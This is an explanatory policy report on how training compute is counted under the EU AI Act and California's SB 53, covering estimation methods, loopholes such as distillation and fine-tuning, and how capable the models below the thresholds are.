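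The Commission uses a narrower count for models without systemic risk, and so for the 10^23 FLOP test of whether a model is general-purpose, which includes only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, shows how much such a count can leave out. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to train on it. Counting the training step alone would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute.

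The cumulative count includes the forward passes used to generate synthetic data, even for samples the provider rejected. If a provider generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. If the whole experiment fails and the provider discards every answer, it can leave the compute out.

Providers can also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public material. Read literally, this rule lets a provider lower its count by publishing a dataset, without changing the model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent as much compute as pre-training the model, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. At that rate, a model with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training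 would have a count of 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP if its synthetic data stayed private and 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP if the provider published the data.

Under the Commission's rule, a provider that merges several models by combining their parameters must add up the compute used to train them. The same applies when it builds a new model from existing parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models, Erben and colleagues instead suggest counting only the component with the most compute. Ten components trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 2 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rule but 2 × 10^24 under theirs. They reason that the combined model mostly reuses abilities its components already have, but they admit that a developer could exploit their rule to hide compute.

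The annex also excludes:

- tests that only diagnose the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming
- research that helps only through the lessons people learn from it
- calculations that the computer repeats to save memory
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of a "parent" model used in distillation, usually called the teacher.

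The last exclusion can be by far the largest. If a company uses 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on the private outputs of a teacher model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, it must count the 10^24 FLOP and the compute that generated the outputs, but none of the teacher's 10^26 FLOP.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Providers can use any estimation method that they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report, but they must document their assumptions. The European Commission describes two methods. One works from the hardware:

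C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (not parameters, as in 6ND), L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed actually achieved. The Commission applies the formula to an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 hours of use on A100 chips. It assumes a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation:

(200,000 × 3,600) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

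That is just above the 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models. But the utilisation is a guess, and Erben and colleagues say it is usually between 20 and 60 per cent. At 40 per cent, the same run comes to 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the indicator.

The other method works from the model's architecture and, for ordinary language models, uses the 6ND formula. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 49 billion active parameters, according to NVIDIA. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. Taking 32 trillion as the figure:

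6 × (49 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware method doesn't require details of the architecture or the data, which companies often keep secret. It also includes any other work the chips did, so a provider may have to subtract excluded work. The architecture method lets a provider count each stage separately, but the total leaves out any stage the provider forgets.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A provider that reported the lower figure when the higher one was right would be off by 40 per cent, which is more than the Commission allows. They recommend that providers calculate both figures and use the geometric mean, but the Commission requires only one.

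### A model on both sides of 10^25

The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 6 per cent below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and it covers only pre-training. According to NVIDIA, DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and distilled them into a single model.

The specialists were teachers in this distillation. The Commission excludes a teacher's training even when the teacher and the final model count as the same model, so DeepSeek could leave out the specialists' training even if it developed them from the same pre-trained model. The broader count that Casper and colleagues propose would include that training.

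The table assumes that training the specialists took 10 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and the final distillation 1 per cent. The first figure is not unreasonably high, since Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for an earlier DeepSeek model, R1-Zero, took 20 per cent as much compute as its pre-training.

| What the estimate includes | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
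| Pre-training, by 6ND | 9.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training and the final distillation | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training, the final distillation and the specialists (which the Commission excludes) | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Pre-training, if a hardware estimate came out 1.4 times higher | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes |

The Commission allows estimates a 30 per cent margin of error, so when the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could still be on the other side of the 10^25 threshold. A provider must notify the Commission once it can foresee that its model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold, so a cautious provider would do so even if its estimate were slightly below 10^25.

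### One model for its whole life

Adding up a model's compute requires first deciding what counts as the same model. The European Commission found this difficult because developers distil, merge and quantise models (quantising means storing parameters less precisely to save memory). It therefore chose a broad definition, under which everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run is the same model.

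Suppose a provider trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, distils it into a small version using another 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and sells both, with the small version at a lower price. On its own, the small version would be far below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission's approach treats it as part of the large model, so the provider must assess and reduce the small version's systemic risks too. This partly makes up for not counting the large model's training compute towards the small version's total. The approach does not cover distillation by a different company, because other rules apply to companies that modify someone else's model.

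A small model with its own large pre-training run is a separate model, even if it shares a name and release date with a bigger one. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, is separate from the 405-billion-parameter version and stays below the threshold.

It is unclear whether some distilled models count as new models. Epoch AI reports that Meta trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models by distillation from a larger one called Behemoth. If a provider starts such a model with fresh parameters and trains it on a large amount of data, it has arguably carried out a new large pre-training run, which would make a new model, but it has also arguably just continued to develop the larger model. The Commission mentions distillation as a reason for its broad definition but gives no rule for telling these cases apart, and the provider has an interest in treating the model as new.

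The Guidelines do not explain whether to add up the compute for versions that start from the same model but do not build on each other. For example, a provider might pre-train a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tune two separate versions, one for coding and one for medicine, with 3 × 10^23 FLOP each. Each version would have taken 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If both versions count as the same model, the total would be 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

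### What SB 53 leaves unsettled

Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a model's total must include compute from the original training run and from any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model.

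The total "shall include" these items, so the list is a minimum and may not be complete. Legislators did not mention synthetic data. If the developer had instead spent the 2 × 10^25 operations generating text for the model to train on, a court would have to decide whether that counted as using computing power to "train" the model.

The sentence refers to "the original training run" in the singular, which suggests that abandoned runs don't count. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends excluding them because the final model does not directly contain anything from them. Casper and colleagues would include them. Excluding abandoned runs would benefit the companies, but it is also easier to apply as a rule, because a failed experiment may inform several later models and nobody can say how much of its computation to count towards each.

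Whether a teacher model's compute counts depends on how the developer makes the smaller model. If the developer starts with new parameters and trains them on the teacher's outputs, the smaller model is probably not a modification of the teacher, so the teacher's compute does not count. If the developer deletes some of the teacher's parameters and continues training the rest, the result looks like a modification, and the total includes all the compute used on the original. Two small models with the same size and abilities could therefore have different legal status in California, which has no equivalent of the EU's whole-life rule to treat them the same way.

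Developers increasingly train with low-precision numbers, which take up 8 bits or fewer. SB 53 does not distinguish between 4-bit and 32-bit operations, so the natural reading is that each counts as one. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum explicitly take this view. Erben and colleagues defend it by pointing out that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

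The EU, unlike California, does not count integer operations, so a provider that trained a model largely with integers could argue that much of the computation falls outside the EU's total. The count is even less certain for experimental "one-bit" models, which replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in 6ND might fall to 0.16 for these models, but they derive that figure from the energy saved, which is a poor basis for counting operations.

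New York and Illinois adopted California's definition, so most of these questions also arise under their laws. New York's regulator might be able to answer some of them by making rules.

### Who can check the figure?

In the EU, the provider calculates its model's total training compute and must notify the Commission if the model meets the threshold. It must also record the compute and training time of any general-purpose model and give the AI Office these details on request. The office can then compare an estimate based on hardware with one based on the model's architecture, or check both against the energy used.

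These checks would catch only a large discrepancy. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of a violation, but estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two. A provider that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24 would be within that factor of two. Because the provider supplies all the inputs, it could also make false figures agree with each other.

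Cloud providers' records could provide independent evidence, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, according to the same study. The Commission's legal power to obtain the records is also unclear. A developer can split its work between cloud providers, or belong to the same company as its provider. Employees who report violations may be a more realistic source of evidence.

California collects even less information, because the transparency report that SB 53 requires does not have to state a model's training compute. A developer that concludes it used 9.8 × 10^25 operations does not have to send its calculation to anyone.

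The best-known outside estimates come from Epoch AI, whose database tracks more than 3,700 models (Epoch AI, *AI scaling*). If a company discloses its chips and training time, Epoch can apply the hardware formula, but it often has to guess the number format and other missing details (Epoch AI, *Estimation*). The usual range for utilisation alone can change an estimate threefold, and not knowing whether the company used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers roughly doubles that range. If both are unknown, the estimate could easily fall on either side of a threshold.

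Some companies publish nothing that helps outsiders estimate training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models released in 2023, only 44 of which had a known compute figure. To find models with undisclosed compute above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Epoch's researchers reviewed developers known to have enough chips. For lesser-known developers, they looked for benchmark scores at least as high as those of the weakest models known to exceed the threshold, as Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* describes. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but inferring compute from performance can make an efficient small model look like a large one.

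Outsiders can sometimes tell which of two models used more training compute without knowing the total for either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more than GPT-5, although the exact numbers are uncertain. That ranking does not establish whether either model's training compute exceeds 10^26.

Epoch AI counts one model for each large training run, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model, much as the Commission's definition would. But its totals leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the Commission includes if the data are private. A model that Epoch AI correctly puts at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be above the EU's threshold.

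Outside experts have disagreed about whether any model exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Brookings wrote that no current model did, and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used more than 10^26 FLOP. Even if that estimate is too high, Brookings appears to have overstated the gap, because Meta's own 2024 figure for Llama 3.1 405B is within a factor of three of the threshold.

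## How capable are the models that fall below the thresholds?

The best models below California's threshold of 10^26 operations are roughly three to eight months behind the best closed models, depending on the test. The strongest open-weight model of late 2026 probably exceeds the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. However, a model just below that threshold has matched a leading closed model about eight months older.

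### The strongest open models

At the start of December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that when Moonshot announced the model in October, it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot built it on the same base as its July model, Kimi K3, and added much more reinforcement learning.

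Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. By the 6ND formula, a model with that many active parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion training tokens and 10^26 after about 160 trillion. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that an earlier Moonshot model was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the largest of the Commission's worked examples used 36 trillion. If K3's token count was in that range, its pre-training took between 9.7 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

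K3.1 Pro is therefore probably above the EU's threshold and well below California's. Even if its pre-training compute is at the top of the range, the rest of its training would have to use more than three times as much for the total to reach 10^26.

Two other strong open models are close to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining comes to about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and any later training would add to that. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, has about 55 billion active parameters and would reach the threshold if it were trained on about 30 trillion tokens.

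For slightly older models, Epoch AI has published both compute estimates and scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
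| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 is below both thresholds and Grok 4 is above both, but their scores are nearly the same. If the estimates are right, Grok 4 used 86 times as much compute. Epoch AI calls the Grok 4 figure speculative, but it would have to be five times too high for the model to be at California's threshold. GPT-4, which the EU presumes to be among the most advanced models because of its compute, scores 20 points lower than DeepSeek-V3.2, which used a fifth as much compute.

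### How many months behind?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days. Raschka took each open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

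The lag grows every day until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November. The lag at release has followed no steady trend: Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026.

Other measurements give longer lags. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time, and finds open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. On cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model four months older on short tasks and one seven months older in simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and one of about seven months on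 a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

| What the test measures | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General ability, Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cyberattack skills (AISI) | Model of June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
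| Cyberattack skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Nine benchmarks in five fields, DeepSeek-V4-Pro only (CAISI) | April 2026 | 8 months |

These lags are for open models, and no one has published a lag for all models below 10^26 operations. The open models discussed here are all far below that figure, but some closed models, probably including GPT-5, are below it too. The best model that California's law leaves out may therefore be better than the best open one.

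A model can also score well overall but be weak in the most dangerous skills. In a joint preliminary test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly worse at cyberattacks than the latest closed models with strong hacking skills. Maier describes how Moonshot then deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) before releasing it.

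### CAISI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The most detailed public test of a model near the EU's threshold comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2026, CAISI ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on chips it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommends, and tested it on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks are not public, so developers could not easily have trained on their questions.

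CAISI combined the results with a method from school testing, which estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question. The probability that a model answers correctly is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then put ability on a scale where every 200 additional points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of answering a question correctly, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance.

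| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
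| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek's model nearly matched the leading models in mathematics and science, but was far behind in hacking and on both non-public tests. Its apparent lag therefore depends heavily on the choice of tests. It looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, but CAISI found it roughly equal to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

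CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to stay ahead, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. Its longer estimate of the lag deserves more weight than one based only on public tests. That estimate offers lawmakers some reassurance, because hacking is much closer to the harms they worry about than competition mathematics is.

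CAISI had earlier tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which Epoch AI estimates took about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, first made many people doubt that a leading model needed a huge training run. It has about 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

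6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek V3's training compute was about a third of the EU's threshold and 3 per cent of California's. DeepSeek used V3 as the base for R1, its first widely known reasoning model. By May 2025, an updated R1 scored the same on Epoch AI's index as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used about eight times as much compute.

DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, based on 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at $2 an hour. The figure is believable for what it covers, because it implies that each chip performed about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second, a third of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

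But the figure covers only the official training of V3. DeepSeek's report excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. Because the figure is a rental price for chip time, it also leaves out salaries and whatever DeepSeek spent to buy chips that it used for other work. It doesn't include the later reinforcement learning that produced R1.

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that final runs made up less than half of that spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek resembled them, it spent more than twice the $5.6 million figure for V3's final run on computing for research and development. The additional spending affects how much a rival would need to develop such a model from scratch, but it doesn't affect V3's legal status, because the laws do not count general research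 towards a model's total.

### How fast the necessary compute falls

V3 could compete with larger models partly because training methods had improved. Better methods include new architectures, cleaner data and more stable ways of adjusting the parameters. They increase algorithmic efficiency, which means a developer needs less computation to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency doubles, the developer needs half the FLOP.

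Kimi K3 is a recent example. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot measured an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times over Kimi K2, released a year earlier. In three-quarters of K3's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Later layers can also receive the output of much earlier ones directly, and each token passes through only 16 of 896 expert subnetworks.

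*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that, across the field, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold fall each year. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the fall was about fourfold a year.

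If the necessary compute falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^25 after this many years:

t = log 10 ÷ log r

The compute needed to match a given model would fall from California's threshold to the EU's in about 30 months at Moonshot's rate of 2.5 times a year, 27 months at Ho and colleagues' central estimate and 20 months at Amodei's. The uncertainty in Ho and colleagues' halving time alone gives a range of about 17 months to nearly four years. Two years is a reasonable working figure. A model that only just qualified as a frontier model in California in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, might therefore be matched by early 2028 by a model below the EU's threshold.

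Individual developers sometimes catch up much faster. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of it on Epoch AI's index with about an eleventh of the compute. Such comparisons are weak evidence of how fast developers catch up in general, because the GPT-5 estimate is speculative and OpenAI may not have used its compute as efficiently as it could. A follower can also learn from the leader, for instance by training on a stronger model's outputs. But for a legal threshold, it makes little difference whether a small model caught up through a better architecture or through imitation.

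The price of using a finished model follows a different, faster trend. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This price also falls when chips become cheaper or companies serve smaller models, so putting 13 into the formula would give about 11 months, which is much too short for training compute.

### What runs on a home computer

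The parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro are public, but few people can run it. The K3 models store most parameters in 4 bits, or half a byte, so 2.8 trillion of them take up about 1.4 terabytes. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take more than 40 cards.

Much smaller models fit on one graphics card, and they improve quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year. If that still holds, a home computer in December 2026 can run a model about as good as the best models of late 2025. But Epoch based this finding on benchmark scores, and CAISI's results suggest that the lag may be longer for hacking and other practical work.

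These models are nearly always below the thresholds because memory limits their number of parameters, and training compute under the 6ND formula is proportional to that number. A dense model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Its developer would have to train it on 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and on 520 trillion to reach 10^26.

Developers have been training open models on more data relative to their size. Epoch AI calculated in August 2025 that training tokens per active parameter had grown about threefold a year since 2022. Recent models used about 20 times more data per parameter than the ratio that Chinchilla, a well-known 2022 study, found best for a fixed amount of training compute. Training a small model this way takes more compute than training a larger one to the same score, but the small model is cheap to run. The EU's threshold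 may therefore eventually cover a few models that fit on a gaming card, though California's almost certainly will not.

### Biological models

A general language model needs a lot of compute partly because it learns about almost everything. Models trained only on DNA or protein sequences can be useful to a biologist, or dangerous, with far less compute. This is the argument for the lower threshold of 10^23 operations that President Biden's 2023 order set for such models.

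Two leading biological models passed that threshold but stayed well below 10^25 FLOP. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024. Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025 by the Arc Institute in California and its partners, took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, based on its 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion DNA letters of training data.

In 2025 researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses in the laboratory. Those viruses cannot infect people. Evo 2's developers had trained it without viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, to make it less useful for designing such viruses. Their precaution suggests that the choice of training data can matter more than the amount of compute, because a small model trained on dangerous viruses could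 be a greater risk than a large one trained without them.

Since President Trump revoked the order, no American or EU compute threshold has been aimed at these models. Lowering the existing thresholds would probably not bring them under the law, because a DNA model is arguably too narrow to count as a general-purpose model under EU law or a foundation model under California's, whatever its training compute.

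There is a reasonable argument for giving developers of sequence models different duties. A sequence model cannot explain laboratory work to a beginner, as a general chatbot might, so it mainly increases what trained biologists can do. But the order's 10^23 figure was a weak basis for those duties, given Heim and Koessler's doubts about scaling laws in biology.

### Do the largest models give enough warning?

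Supporters of a high threshold can accept that smaller models catch up and still argue that new dangers appear first in the most advanced models, so a law covering those models gives everyone else time to prepare.

Recent experience with hacking supports this. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had measured. GLM-5.2, released in June, only matched closed models from February 2026 and November 2025. CAISI also judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Governments and software companies therefore had some months to respond before anyone could download a model with the new abilities.

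The warning time is getting shorter, though. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI now measures a lag of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten, and warns that defenders have less time to prepare. California receives large developers' summaries of internal risk assessments about every three months, which could use up most of a four-month lag. But developers have new models for some time before releasing them, so a law that covers internal use can give an earlier warning than public test scores suggest.

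A warning also helps only if the law covers the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, was trained with only two-thirds of the compute set by California's threshold. Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, one of the two models behind the April jump, so outsiders cannot use it to confirm that GPT-5.5 would count as a frontier model. The early-warning argument therefore supports the EU's lower threshold better than the American one. It is weak for biological sequence models, because their abilities may not appear first in a larger general model.

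In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already published the fixes in its source code, but users had not yet received the updates. An attacker with a model about six months behind the leading models could have attacked users before the updates reached them.

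## Can training methods raise capability without raising the counted compute?

Yes, and AI developers already use several such methods to make models cheaper. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) covers four: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model to train a new one, enlarging a trained model, and using more computation to answer each question. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote it while President Biden's order was in force, before the European Commission's Guidelines and the three state laws closed some of the gaps they found.

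They also estimate how much training compute each technique saves, so that legislators can correct for it. They warn that these estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

| Technique | What counts in the EU's systemic-risk total | What counts in California, New York and Illinois | Correction that Pistillo and Villalobos propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | All of it | All of it | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
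| Distillation and other reuse | Generating private training data, but not training the teacher | Probably not training the teacher; generating data is unclear | Cover any model whose teacher was above the threshold, or lower the threshold up to tenfold |
| Enlarging a trained model | The original training and the added training | Probably both | Lower the threshold by half, or by four-fifths to be cautious |
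| More computation per answer | Nothing | Nothing | Convert the extra computation into training compute and add it |

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A small amount of fine-tuning can make a model much more useful. Pistillo and Villalobos compare three families of fine-tuned language models with the models they were built from. The fine-tuning took less than a tenth of the original training compute in every case, but it could raise test scores significantly, particularly on narrow tasks. Fine-tuning usually brings out abilities a model already has rather than adding new ones. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one exception, a method called UL2R, which greatly improved results with only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute.

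Their 15 per cent figure is meant to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining in disguise. They looked for the smallest increase in compute that would detectably improve a model's general ability. In data from the Chinchilla study, the loss varied by about 1 per cent by chance, so they required a fall of 2 per cent. They took the loss to be proportional to C^−0.15, which gives the necessary increase in compute:

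0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4 per cent more compute, which they round up to 15. The result depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent of −0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, the same improvement would take about 50 per cent more compute. The calculation is also for a longer pre-training run, so it has little bearing on fine-tuning with carefully chosen examples.

Training practice has also changed since then. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training, but the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took an estimated 20 per cent. A developer that exceeds 15 per cent today may just be training a reasoning model in the normal way.

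Biden's order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. California's vetoed SB 1047 apparently would have counted it only if training the starting model had already taken more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts fine-tuning regardless of how much compute the starting model used, as do the New York and Illinois laws that copied its definition.

These laws are stricter than the proposed correction. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with 1.2 × 10^25, or 13 per cent as much. Pistillo and Villalobos would not count the fine-tuning, so the model would stay below the threshold. The three states' laws do count it, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26 and makes the model a frontier model.

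The laws give the same weight to an operation spent on reinforcement learning as to one spent on pre-training, though the reinforcement learning operation may improve a model's coding more. Even a complete count of operations is therefore not a good measure of capability.

### Distillation and other reuse

In distillation, a small model benefits from a stronger model's training without repeating it. Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two reinforcement learning techniques. In kickstarting, trained agents demonstrate a task to a new agent, which can then surpass them. In reincarnation, a developer uses earlier agents to train a new one more quickly. One kickstarted agent needed about a tenth as many steps to match an agent trained from scratch. Reincarnation cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the earlier agent, but only by a factor of 2 to 5 when the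 aim was to surpass it.

The evidence for a tenfold saving in language models is weaker. Some of the examples compare only size. TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the model it learned from, but that doesn't establish that it is equally capable or that it took 7.5 times less compute to train. In a better comparison from the same paper, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute than ordinary models with the same performance. That is a 2.5-fold saving, so tenfold is better read as an upper limit.

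Newer results do not isolate the effect of training methods. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with far less compute, for example, but better architecture and data could explain much of that.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two changes. A law could cover every model whose teacher model was above the threshold, or it could lower the threshold for reused models to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. They consider this manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 by the end of 2024. But they note that the number could grow quickly, since a team of six built Orca, a model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

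The lower EU threshold would cover some modest models. A distilled model with the training compute of Qwen3-8B, about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, would exceed it, although the model would fit on one graphics card and be far from the most advanced. Lawmakers would also have to specify how much training text from other models makes a model "distilled", since many developers use some. New York dropped its distillation clause in 2026.

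A developer might also train a teacher above the threshold and release only the student. In the EU, the two will often count as one model if the same provider makes both. In California, a large developer's framework and its reports on internal use must cover the teacher. But only a frontier model needs a transparency report, so the developer could release the student without one.

### A student of another company's model

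The law is less clear when two companies are involved. Suppose company A trains a frontier model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it. Company B collects 500 billion tokens of the model's answers and keeps them private. It then trains a new model with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including those answers. By the 6ND formula, B's training takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations.

Generating the answers also took computation. If A's model has 200 billion active parameters, it used about 2 × 200 billion operations per token, or about 2 × 10^23 operations for 500 billion tokens.

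| What the total includes | Operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the states' 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's own training | 1.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| B's training and the generation of A's answers | 2.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Both of these and the training of A's model | 3.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

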